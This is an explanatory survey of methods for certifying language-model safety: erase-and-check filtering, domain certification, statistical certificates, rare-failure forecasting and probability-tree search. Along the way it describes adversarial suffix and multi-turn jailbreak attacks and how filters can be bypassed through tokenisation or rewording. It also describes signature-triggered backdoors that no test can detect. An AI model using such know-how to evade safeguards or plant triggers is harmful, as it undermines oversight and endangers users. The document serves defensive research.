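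Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured the trade-off between a proof's length and the tightness of its bound for 102 proof strategies. They found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations more faithful to the model give tighter bounds. A proof's length and bound can therefore be used to test an explanation, since a mistaken account of the weights will not support a short proof with a tight bound.

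They call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". If the small deviations from the pattern have no structure, a short proof has to use the worst case for each one, and the overestimates can grow from layer to layer, as they do with interval bounds. A large language model has many layers, and there is no complete explanation of it to start from. There is also no simple correct answer, such as the largest number, to compare its output with.

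### Erasing what an attacker added

Adding a component whose behaviour is simple to bound is sometimes easier than analysing the model itself. For example, ordinary code can set the probability of one token to zero before each choice, so the system never produces that token, whatever the prompt. Erase-and-check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), gives a less obvious guarantee of this kind for attacks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter.

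The filter is an oracle, such as a trained classifier, that labels a text harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, the system does the following:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter labelled any of these versions harmful.

If the filter labels a request P harmful when it stands alone, the system also refuses P when an attacker adds a suffix of up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions is exactly P. The proof assumes nothing about the filter except that it always gives the same answer to the same text. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the guarantee covers about 10⁹⁴ suffixes for each such request with 21 runs of the filter.

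The guarantee applies to tokens, so it depends on how the tokeniser splits text. If an attacker types an "s" straight after "bomb", the tokeniser may produce the single token "bombs", and removing tokens from the end will never restore the original request. A system that receives raw text would have to erase characters instead, or otherwise ensure that the versions it checks include every possible original.

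Attackers can also add tokens in other places, and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* considers three kinds of attack. The number of versions to check rises steeply. For a prompt of 120 tokens:

| Added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 2,211 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 288,101 |
| Up to 20, scattered anywhere | more than 10²² |

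Running time is therefore the method's main limitation. Its accuracy on safe prompts also falls as the number of erased tokens grows, especially when the language model Llama 2 is the filter, because each additional version is another chance of a false alarm. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would refuse 19% of safe prompts. Real false alarms are not independent, since the versions resemble each other, but shortening a text can also create new ones. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" no longer reads as innocent when cut to its first four words.

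The guarantee itself causes some false alarms. If the filter flags "How do I build a bomb", the system must refuse every continuation within the limit, including "calorimeter for a chemistry class". A bomb calorimeter is a standard instrument for measuring heat, but the guarantee also applies to suffixes that change the meaning of a request.

The guarantee also excludes every harmful request that the filter misses without added tokens. A paraphrase counts as a new request, so only the filter's ordinary accuracy protects against an attacker who rewords the question. If the filter catches 95% of the harmful requests in a test collection, the guarantee covers those requests with any permitted suffix. The share of future harmful requests it will cover has to be estimated statistically.

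### Bounding the response for every prompt

Another method gives a bound that holds for every prompt, including paraphrases and attacks nobody has thought of. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde et al., 2025) considers a language model deployed for a narrow purpose, such as answering tax questions, and aims to limit the probability that someone gets it to write about anything else. Its algorithm, VALID, adds a second language model, the guide, trained on text from the intended domain. The guide assigns a probability G(y) to each response y without seeing the prompt.

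The main model proposes a response y to a prompt x, and its probability of doing so is L(y | x). The system releases y only if

L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y)

where c is a limit set in advance. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it refuses to answer.

To derive the bound, fix any prompt and any response y. If L(y | x) is above c × G(y), the system never releases y. If it is not, each attempt produces y with a probability of at most c × G(y). With at most T attempts, the probability that the system ever releases y is therefore at most

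T × c × G(y)

The prompt x does not appear in this formula, so the bound holds for every prompt, however long. An attacker may cause the main model to give y a probability close to 1, but this only makes the system reject y.

The limit c has to be large because the guide assigns probabilities without seeing the user's prompt. Suppose the main model gives each token of a good 50-token answer a probability of 0.5, while the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio is 10 per token, or 10⁵⁰ for the whole answer, so c must allow a factor of 10 for every token. If the guide gives each token of a 50-token poison recipe a probability of 0.001, the whole recipe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. With one attempt, the bound is 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the system will effectively never output that exact text, even with such a large c.

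Each attempt requires one response from the main model and one evaluation by the guide. A stricter limit also makes the system reject more good answers, particularly those that repeat details from the prompt. If an answer contains a rare surname to which the guide assigns a probability of one in a million, that name alone uses up the allowance of six tokens. Emde and colleagues still report that VALID is effective in several settings, even when the guide has limited language skills. The guide can therefore be a small model, which keeps the added computation low.

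The bound is much weaker for short responses. A two-token response with a guide probability of 0.001 per token has a bound of 100 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 10,000. The guide has to give a high probability to short responses that are normal in the domain, such as "Yes", so the system may answer "Yes" when someone asks whether to stop taking their medicine. Because the guide's probabilities do not depend on the prompt, the bound cannot exclude a response that is harmful only as an answer to a particular question.

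A tiny bound on each response does not imply a tiny bound on a whole topic. There are about 10²³⁵ texts of 50 tokens, and a poison recipe can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Adding up the bounds for all off-topic responses of 50 tokens gives T × 10⁵⁰ times the total probability that the guide assigns to them. If one in a million of the guide's responses is off topic, the sum is at least 10⁴⁴, which restricts nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. To bring the sum below 1% with a single attempt (T = 1), the guide's total would have to be under 10⁻⁵², and no feasible number of samples could confirm that.

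VALID can guarantee that, for any prompt, a system will almost never release any text on a given list, such as a million known passages. Bounding the total probability of all harmful wordings requires adding up the main model's own probabilities, which so far is possible only for one fixed prompt at a time.

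## Guarantees from random samples

A tester who cannot analyse a model can draw random prompts, run the model on them and count the failures. This requires only a distribution to draw from, an oracle to judge the responses and permission to query the model, so it works even for commercial models whose weights are secret. The result is probability coverage, an upper limit on the failure rate under that distribution at a chosen level of confidence.

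### A sample without failures

If a model fails with probability p on each independently drawn test input, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so passing them is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. Its chance of passing 300 tests is 4.9%.

An upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

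(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and 0.05 is close to e⁻³, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Samples, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

The 95% describes the procedure, in which a model whose failure rate is above the limit gets a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular model is below the limit, which also depends on how common bad models are. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one gets a clean sample is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The number of versions tried therefore matters when judging a clean result.

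If a model handles three million random samples without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails at most about once in a million uses. A model with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that a billion uses would produce at most one expected failure, the tester would need about 3 billion samples without a failure. In general, the test has to be about three times as large as the use it is meant to cover.

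### Samples that contain failures

When some of the samples fail, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out its two equations. For x failures in n samples and 95% confidence:

- The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%.
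- The lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%.

With 4 failures in 1,000 random samples, the observed failure rate is 0.4% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11% to 1.02%. If the sampling were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate, whatever that rate is.

The interval splits the 5% error probability between its two ends, so its upper limit for a sample with no failures is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The figure of 3/n is also correct, but it comes from a one-sided bound, which sets only an upper limit.

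Both bounds assume independent draws. Running 100 random prompts ten times each does not give 1,000 independent draws from the prompt distribution, because any dangerous kind of prompt missing from the 100 is also missing from all 1,000 runs.

The average failure rate also does not show how failures are distributed across prompts. The rate is one in a million whether one prompt in a million always causes a failure or every prompt causes a failure once in a million attempts. In the first case, anyone who finds such a prompt can make the model fail every time.

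### Certificates over prompt distributions

Several groups have used these intervals to produce what they call certificates for language models. Each certificate specifies a prompt distribution and an oracle, and gives an interval for the probability that the model's response is acceptable.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, tested whether models respond differently when a prompt mentions a different demographic group. One of their collections has 250 unfinished sentences about professions, each of which the model completes once for a man and once for a woman. A detector then compares the two completions. For each sentence they drew 50 random prefixes to put in front of both prompts, from three distributions:

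- *Random prefixes* are meaningless strings of tokens.
- *Mixtures* start from a known jailbreak, a text written to get round a model's safety training. The sampler inserts instructions from other jailbreaks and replaces some tokens at random.
- *Soft prefixes* add noise to the jailbreak's embedding, which is possible only with access to the model's internals.

Some of their results for the profession sentences, averaged over all 250 certificates, are:

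| Model | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Interval with random prefixes | Interval with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92% to 100% | 60% to 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |

GPT-4 resisted the original jailbreak almost perfectly but did worse against random variations of it, which a test with one fixed text would have missed. With 50 samples, the best possible interval is 93% to 100%, even for a model that never fails. The averages summarize certificates that each have up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so a dozen of the 250 could be wrong.

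The detector agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases. If people disagreed with it on 24% of the certified responses, a guarantee that the detector finds 93% of them unbiased would imply only that people find at least 69% unbiased. In several instances, models also counted as unbiased because they refused to answer.

A similar method can certify whether a model answers questions correctly. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, generated questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities linked by named relations. *Lumos* (2025) describes one such distribution of questions in ordinary language. The sampler picks a drug, then a disease it treats, then a disease for which it is contraindicated (should not be prescribed). The question is which drug fits both descriptions. The sampler adds background text and three wrong drugs, and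 shuffles the four options. Because every step is random, a short procedure defines far more prompts than anyone could list.

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh built 9 distributions from a medical graph and 50 from a graph of Wikipedia facts, and drew 250 samples from each. They then repeated the test with shuffled background text and added passages about related but irrelevant entities. The average intervals were:

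| Model | Wikipedia facts | With distracting text | Medical facts | With distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80% to 89% | 64% to 75% | 97% to 100% | 92% to 98% |
| GPT-4o | 80% to 89% | 62% to 74% | 97% to 100% | 85% to 95% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54% to 66% | 33% to 45% | 93% to 98% | 75% to 85% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 30% to 41% | 22% to 33% | 43% to 56% | 39% to 52% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87% for Wikipedia facts on a fixed set of questions without distracting text, well above the interval for the noisier prompts. These models are old, but the drop shows how much a certificate depends on details of the distribution that a headline figure would leave out. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) again reports weaknesses exposed by natural noise in prompts.

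### Certificates over conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns, so that each message looks innocent. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, bound the probability that a model reveals a specified harmful target at any turn of a random conversation. They start with a finite set of queries and link those with similar meanings. A conversation then follows one of these rules:

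- *Random node*: pick each query at random from those not yet used.
- *Graph path*: make each query a neighbour of the one before. In one version, the last query must come from a set chosen for its closeness to the target.
- *Adaptive with rejection*: after the model answers a query, favour neighbours closer to the target. After a refusal, favour neighbours further away.

Under the adaptive rule, each query depends on the model's response to the previous one. The bound still applies because each sample is a whole conversation, and the conversations are drawn independently.

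For the worst model, the certified lower limit on the failure rate reached 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest of the models tested, while Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks. In the successful attacks, harmless extra questions often made a refusal less likely, and earlier turns supplied context that made the target clearer. A shorter article with the same title, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, explains that a ChatGPT-based judge labels the responses, so the judge's mistakes can make the intervals wrong too.

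Wang and colleagues illustrate the scale with 100 queries, which form 10 billion (100⁵) sequences of length five if queries can repeat. They write that an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would imply that at least 40% of the sequences can trigger a catastrophic response. This follows if all sequences are equally likely, but if the sampling rule favours some sequences, a few of them could account for most of the 40%.

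In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) sample only the prompts and compute a deterministic bound on the responses to each one. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a threshold. For every task and model they tested, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their distribution are risky.

All these certificates are more useful for identifying bad models than for approving good ones. Fifty samples are enough to show that a model fails most of the time, but even 250 samples without a failure don't rule out a failure rate above 1%.

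### Estimating rates too small to observe

If failures are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, a tester can try to estimate their rate from other evidence. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways of doing this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small transformers and precisely defined input distributions.

One of them is importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a prompt consists of three tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the model fails when all three belong to a certain set of ten. The failure rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now draw each token from the set of ten half of the time, and from the other 990 otherwise. One sample in eight fails. Every failing prompt is 125,000 times as likely as before,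 so each failure counts as 1/125,000. If 100 of 800 samples fail, the estimate is

(100 / 800) × (1 / 125,000) = one in a million

which is correct, and took 800 samples instead of millions.

The estimate can be far too low if the model has a second cause of failure that the tester does not know about. Suppose the model also fails when all three tokens belong to a different set of 20. This raises the true rate to nine in a million, but the altered sampler produces such a prompt only about once in a million draws, so the 800 samples will almost certainly include none. The estimate will then be a ninth of the true rate, with nothing to indicate a problem. A rigorous upper limit would have to allow for unseen causes, which would remove most of the reduction in samples needed.

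The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. Suppose the gap between a forbidden token's score and the highest score among the other tokens averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the forbidden token wins about three times in 10 million. But a few thousand samples contain almost no information about values five standard deviations from the mean, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

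Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation and that both beat ordinary sampling. They could check this because their models were small enough to run on a vast number of inputs. The same check is not feasible for a failure that a large model produces once in a trillion uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small tests to predict risk at the scale of deployment. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Testers can measure this even for a query that has never produced a failure, because they can compute the probability of a particular response from the model's token probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues then study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

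Suppose that in a test of 10,000 queries, the hundredth-largest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ and the largest is 10⁻⁴. One query in 100 reaches the first value and one in 10,000 reaches the second, so a hundredfold increase in queries halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the largest elicitation probability will be 10⁻², or 1%, among a million queries and 10% among 100 million. The method fits a curve of this kind from extreme value statistics.

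Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The 10% forecast above would lie beyond that range. A few queries can also change a forecast substantially. If the largest value in the test had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the same two-point calculation would give 0.075% for a million queries instead of 1%. If users of the finished product ask a kind of question that the test did not include, the curve describes a different population of queries from theirs.

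Nazeri and colleagues object that both studies give empirical estimates without guaranteeing their accuracy, and they make the same objection to later work. Angell and colleagues draw responses from an unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference, while Zhao and colleagues train a predictor of harmfulness to steer sampling towards rare harmful responses. These refinements make failures easier to find, but the estimates still omit any harmful response that the unsafe version or the predictor never leads to. Such methods help decide where to look and give early warning of trouble. A claim that the failure rate is below some limit also needs an argument about the cases the search did not reach.

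### Leaving the tested distribution

Even a rigorous bound applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose a developer draws 3 million prompts from ordinary use, of which one in 1,000 is a medical question, and finds no failures. The overall failure rate is then below one in a million with 95% confidence. But the sample contained only about 3,000 medical questions, so the failure rate on medical questions could be as high as one in 1,000. If a hospital adopts the model and asks it only medical questions, the failure rate there could be a thousand times the certified limit.

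If no input is more than K times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in the test. For example, a developer who expects the share of medical questions to grow no more than tenfold, with the mix otherwise unchanged, can multiply the limit on the failure rate by ten and keep a valid guarantee.

The distribution also includes the model's settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to a single prompt at two values of temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A certificate for the lower temperature would not apply to a user who can change it.

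K has no useful limit when an attacker chooses the inputs. The random prefixes in the bias study include, in principle, every jailbreak of a given length, and Chaudhary and colleagues note that each has a nonzero probability. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular 100-token prefix has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the certificate would be the same whether or not such a jailbreak existed. An attacker who finds one can use it every time. Chaudhary and colleagues accordingly describe their certificates as measuring average-case behaviour.

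### Planted behaviour that no test finds

An attacker who trains the model can plant an input that no tester will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), using digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. That last property is an assumption, but much of internet security already relies on it.

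The altered model works as follows:

1. It treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is valid, it gives the output that the attacker wants.
3. Otherwise it gives the same output as the original model.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test with query access to both models can find an input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. The models differ only on inputs with valid signatures, so a procedure that found one would have forged a signature. The result covers random sampling as well as searches that adapt to earlier answers. A real tester would usually be worse off, because they would have no copy of the original model for comparison.

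The theorem does not contradict the 3/n bound. Suppose one random input in 2¹²⁸ carries a valid signature. The failure rate under the sampled distribution would then be far below the limit certified by a billion samples without a failure, but the holder of the key could still cause a failure at will.

The black-box result leaves open whether someone who reads the weights could notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that for certain simple networks built from random features, no efficient test can detect a backdoor, even given a full description of the network and its training data. Both results concern a dishonest trainer, and neither implies that ordinary training produces backdoors by accident. A buyer who cannot rule out a dishonest trainer needs evidence about how the model was made, because no number of queries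 can provide it.

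## Searching a language model's possible responses

Random sampling uses only a model's responses. Anyone who can also read the probability of each next token can calculate the probabilities of whole responses and add them up. For a single prompt, this gives limits on the chance of a violation that hold with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

### A tree with known probabilities

The possible responses to a fixed prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and a response is complete when a branch adds the end marker. This tree is a language model's closest equivalent to the tree of paths that King's method builds for a program. King's tree forks where different inputs lead to different instructions, and each branch has a condition. With the prompt fixed, the response tree forks because the surrounding program picks tokens at random, so each branch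 has a probability instead.

Suppose one run of the model on the prompt gives a probability of 0.6 that the response ends immediately, 0.3 that it continues with token A, and 0.1 that it continues with token B. A second run gives a probability of 0.9 that the response ends safely after A and 0.1 that it ends in a violation. Nobody has yet looked at what follows B.

| Response | Probability | Status |
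|---|---|---|
| Ends at once | 0.6 | satisfies the property |
| A, then a safe ending | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | satisfies the property |
| A, then a violation | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | violates the property |
| Anything that starts with B | 0.1 | unresolved |

The probability that a response satisfies the property is at least 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87 and at most 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. The gap of 0.1 is the unresolved mass, the total probability of the responses that the search has not yet classified. If a third run shows that B leads to a safe ending with probability 0.2 and to a violation with probability 0.8, the probability of satisfying the property is exactly 0.89.

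Two runs of the model produced an interval 0.1 wide. At this failure rate, a Clopper–Pearson interval of that width would require roughly 160 sampled responses and could still miss the true value.

The search can sometimes settle a branch before the response is complete. If the property is that a response never contains a certain word, every continuation of a beginning that contains the word violates the property, so the search can add the beginning's whole probability to the probability of a violation. This shortcut is invalid for some oracles. For example, an oracle that evaluates whole responses might reject a text that opens with an insult but accept a longer one that goes on to criticise the insult.

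### Keeping only the likely tokens

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tree of possible responses has about 3 × 10²³ branches after five tokens, so every practical method leaves most of it unexplored. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the likely tokens. The same researchers ran language models on the frozen lake, and their tool here, LLMCHECKER, also passes its result to the model checker Storm.

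At each step, LLMCHECKER takes tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches α or it has taken k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a single terminal state for all other tokens. The user chooses a function that gives each text a number, such as the count of male terms minus the count of female terms, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that this number ever crosses a limit.

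The idea rests on a measurement. Over 153 prompts, the three likeliest next tokens of Google's Gemma models had an average combined probability above 90%. But the small remainder can matter. With α = 0.8, LLMCHECKER would treat the example above as follows:

- After the prompt, it keeps the immediate ending and A, which together have probability 0.9, and drops B.
- After A, it keeps only the safe ending, which has probability 0.9 on its own, and drops the violation.

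It would report a violation probability of zero, although the true value is at least 0.03 and could be as high as 0.13.

The loss grows with length. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The share can be smaller if the limit of k tokens ends a step before it reaches 80%. Gross and colleagues used α = 0.8, k = 15 and five tokens to look for gendered terms after the words "The player won because". Five of their twelve results are zero to four decimal places. A zero does not show that gendered terms are rare, because these settings would allow up to two thirds of the full model's responses to lie outside the tree. Another test, on readability, used α = 0.6 over ten tokens. If each step keeps 60%, ten steps keep 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

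Gross and colleagues correctly claim exact results only for the reduced process. The probability they report of reaching a violation is also a lower bound for the full model, provided the terminal state does not itself count as a violation. Adding the leftover probability, which their results do not list, would give an upper bound.

For the smaller Gemma model over two tokens, with α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the probability of a male term from 0.004 to 0.005 and increased the time to build the tree from 29 seconds to 637. Searching longer responses adds more time than raising k. The five-token tree for Mistral 7B had about 255,000 states, and took over six hours to build and nearly seven to check.

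### A lower limit on harm

In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues aimed for a statement about the full model. They use the fact that the harmful responses found in any part of the tree have a total probability no greater than that of all harmful responses. A search can therefore use any rule of thumb to decide where to look, and its running total is still a sound lower limit on the probability of a harmful response. A poor rule only makes the limit less informative.

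Their rule comes from the model's internal values. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model, average the internal values for each group, and take the difference as a direction that points towards harm. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Score each unfinished response by its probability and by how closely its internal values align with the harmful direction.
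2. Extend the response with the highest score by its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.
3. If the oracle flags one of the new texts, add its probability to the total and stop extending it, on the assumption that a harmful beginning stays harmful.
4. After half the budget, extend promising texts with the single most probable token each time, to bring more of them to a conclusion.

The seven experiments used three open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each experiment had one prompt asking for help with something dangerous or illegal, a limit of 128 tokens, and in most cases a short list of banned terms as the oracle. Within 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling often produced no harmful response, so its lower limit was zero. The tree search usually found some. For one prompt at temperature 1, the tree search's lower limit was about 4 × 10⁻⁷, while the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson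 interval was 5%.

Finding a harmful response proves that the model can produce one, and developers can use the harmful texts the search returns in training. In one experiment, the search found an odd token that was always among the ten most likely but rarely chosen. After that token, the model gave harmful responses. Randomly sampling a thousand tokens would probably have missed it.

However, the limit can greatly underestimate how often harm occurs. In two of the experiments at temperature 1, between 2.5% and 10% of the sampled responses were harmful, but the sound lower limit stayed below 10⁻⁸. This happens because a long response can be worded in an enormous number of ways. If every token of a 30-token response has probability 0.5, that exact response has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, so a search that finds a hundred like it has covered only about one ten-millionth of the total probability.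 Sampling avoids this problem because it counts harmful responses instead of adding up their probabilities.

The method also cannot show that a prompt is safe, only that it is risky, because it never adds up the harmless responses.

### Limits on both sides

BEAVER, a tool built by Wadhwa and colleagues, tracks both kinds of response. They have revised their paper substantially, and the description and figures here come from its third version, which tests five models on three tasks. The headline claim that BEAVER finds 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky cases as the baseline comes from an earlier version, which covered twelve models and four properties.

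The search starts from the empty response, with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 on the probability of satisfying the property. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the unresolved sequence with the highest probability.
2. If the sequence is incomplete, run the model once and replace the sequence with all its one-token continuations.
3. If it is complete, consult the oracle. Add its probability to the lower limit if the oracle accepts it, or subtract it from the upper limit if the oracle rejects it.
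4. Stop when no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget runs out.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a request to list files by writing a shell command. The oracle rejects any response that contains `rm`, which deletes files, or either of two other risky strings. The most likely first tokens are `ls` (0.60), `echo` (0.15) and `rm` (0.12). With ε = 0.08, the search runs the model eight times and stops with limits of 0.58 and 0.91. The gap is 0.33, about four times the tolerance, because ε caps the probability of each unresolved sequence, not their sum.

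If the search also calls the oracle on unfinished commands, it can reject everything that starts with `rm` or `chmod`, which are both forbidden strings, as soon as that token appears. This avoids three of the eight runs and lowers the upper limit to 0.83.

In practice, BEAVER keeps at most 500 continuations per step and drops the least likely sequences when its list grows past 10,000. Unlike LLMCHECKER, it adds the probability of everything it drops to the upper limit, as if all those responses were acceptable, so the limits still hold for the full model. On average, this pruning added 0.02 or less to the gap between the limits on two of the tasks and 0.024 on the third.

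### What the optimality theorem promises

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. Adding a token never raises a sequence's probability, so every beginning of a sequence more probable than ε is also more probable than ε. Any such method must expand every sequence more probable than ε before it can stop. BEAVER always takes the most probable sequence next, so it expands exactly these sequences.

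The same reasoning limits how many times the search must run the model. Different sequences of the same length are mutually exclusive, so at each length fewer than 1/ε sequences can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and a maximum of 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 runs, however large the vocabulary.

The theorem does not guarantee the narrowest interval for a given number of runs. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4, and any other first token ends the response acceptably. A is followed by one of 1,000 equally likely tokens, while B always ends the response at once. BEAVER expands A first, which leaves the interval 0.9 wide. Expanding B first would have narrowed it to 0.5. No method can determine this beforehand, but a good guess about which branches end soon could give a narrower interval than BEAVER's.

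### Results for short responses

The experiments cover three tasks:

- *Privacy*: the prompt gives five names with their email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails, and then a sixth name. A response violates the property if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the corpus. The limit is 16 tokens.
- *Secure code*: the model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before a line labelled insecure. A set of 64 pattern-matching rules decides whether the continuation is insecure. The limit is 32 tokens.
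- *Toxicity*: the model finishes a provocative sentence. A classifier called Detoxify scores the text after every token, and a score of 0.5 or more is a violation. The limit is again 32 tokens.

Each prompt combines one of these requests with a system prompt meant to break down the model's safety training. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task. They call a prompt risky if the upper limit shows that more than 10% of responses violate the property, safe if the lower limit shows that fewer than 10% do, and open if the limits show neither.

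| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

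A model's rank depends on the task. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but about as many as the others for privacy. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, has the most for secure code.

Across the five models, the method leaves 6% of the privacy prompts undecided, compared with 21% for toxicity and 46% for secure code. An email address is short, and a few candidates are usually much more likely than the rest, so an average of 19 runs per prompt was enough to decide most privacy prompts. Code can continue in many ways, and nearly half of the secure code prompts were still undecided after an average of 1,139 runs.

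Resolving more prompts takes much more computation. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B on secure code, the average number of runs rose from 219 to 6,126 and the number of unresolved prompts fell from 176 to 99. Most of the newly resolved prompts were safe. This makes sense because proving a prompt safe requires accounting for at least 90% of the probability, whereas 10% is enough to prove it risky.

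The privacy figures may overstate memorisation. On average, each model assigns about half of its probability to responses containing an address from the list, but the five examples come from the same email domain as the target. If every address at a company follows one pattern, a model could produce a real address without having memorised it.

### How it compares with sampling

The baseline in these experiments also gives guaranteed limits. It draws complete responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. Repeats add nothing, and every draw requires one run of the model per token.

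BEAVER did better than the baseline on every task. For toxicity, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the runs. For secure code, it identified 1.2 times as many with two thirds of the runs. For privacy, the two methods agreed on nearly every prompt, but the baseline needed 13 times as many runs.

This does not show that BEAVER beats ordinary statistical sampling, which counts failures and computes a confidence interval. On Gemma-3-12B's toxicity prompts, BEAVER used an average of 595 runs per prompt and showed that, averaged over the prompts, at least 68% of the probability goes to toxic responses. Sampling 20 responses of up to 32 tokens would take at most 640 runs. If 14 of the 20 were toxic, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval would be 46%, far above the 10% threshold for a risky prompt. The baseline failed on most of these prompts because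 it added up individual probabilities, which is a poor use of random samples.

Unlike intervals estimated by sampling, BEAVER's limits cannot be wrong by chance. A team that computes 95% confidence intervals for thousands of prompts should expect some of the intervals to be wrong, whereas BEAVER leaves a prompt undecided when it cannot reach a conclusion. It also returns the violating responses and their probabilities. For a single prompt with a high failure rate, though, sampling is simpler and takes about as little computation.

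Wadhwa and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models. It found fewer risky prompts than BEAVER in all four comparisons. The largest difference was on toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, where it found 20 and BEAVER found 47.

### From single prompts to a distribution

Each tree applies to one exact prompt, so a small change in wording requires a new tree and may change the answer. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their test sentence with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability of a male term changed considerably.

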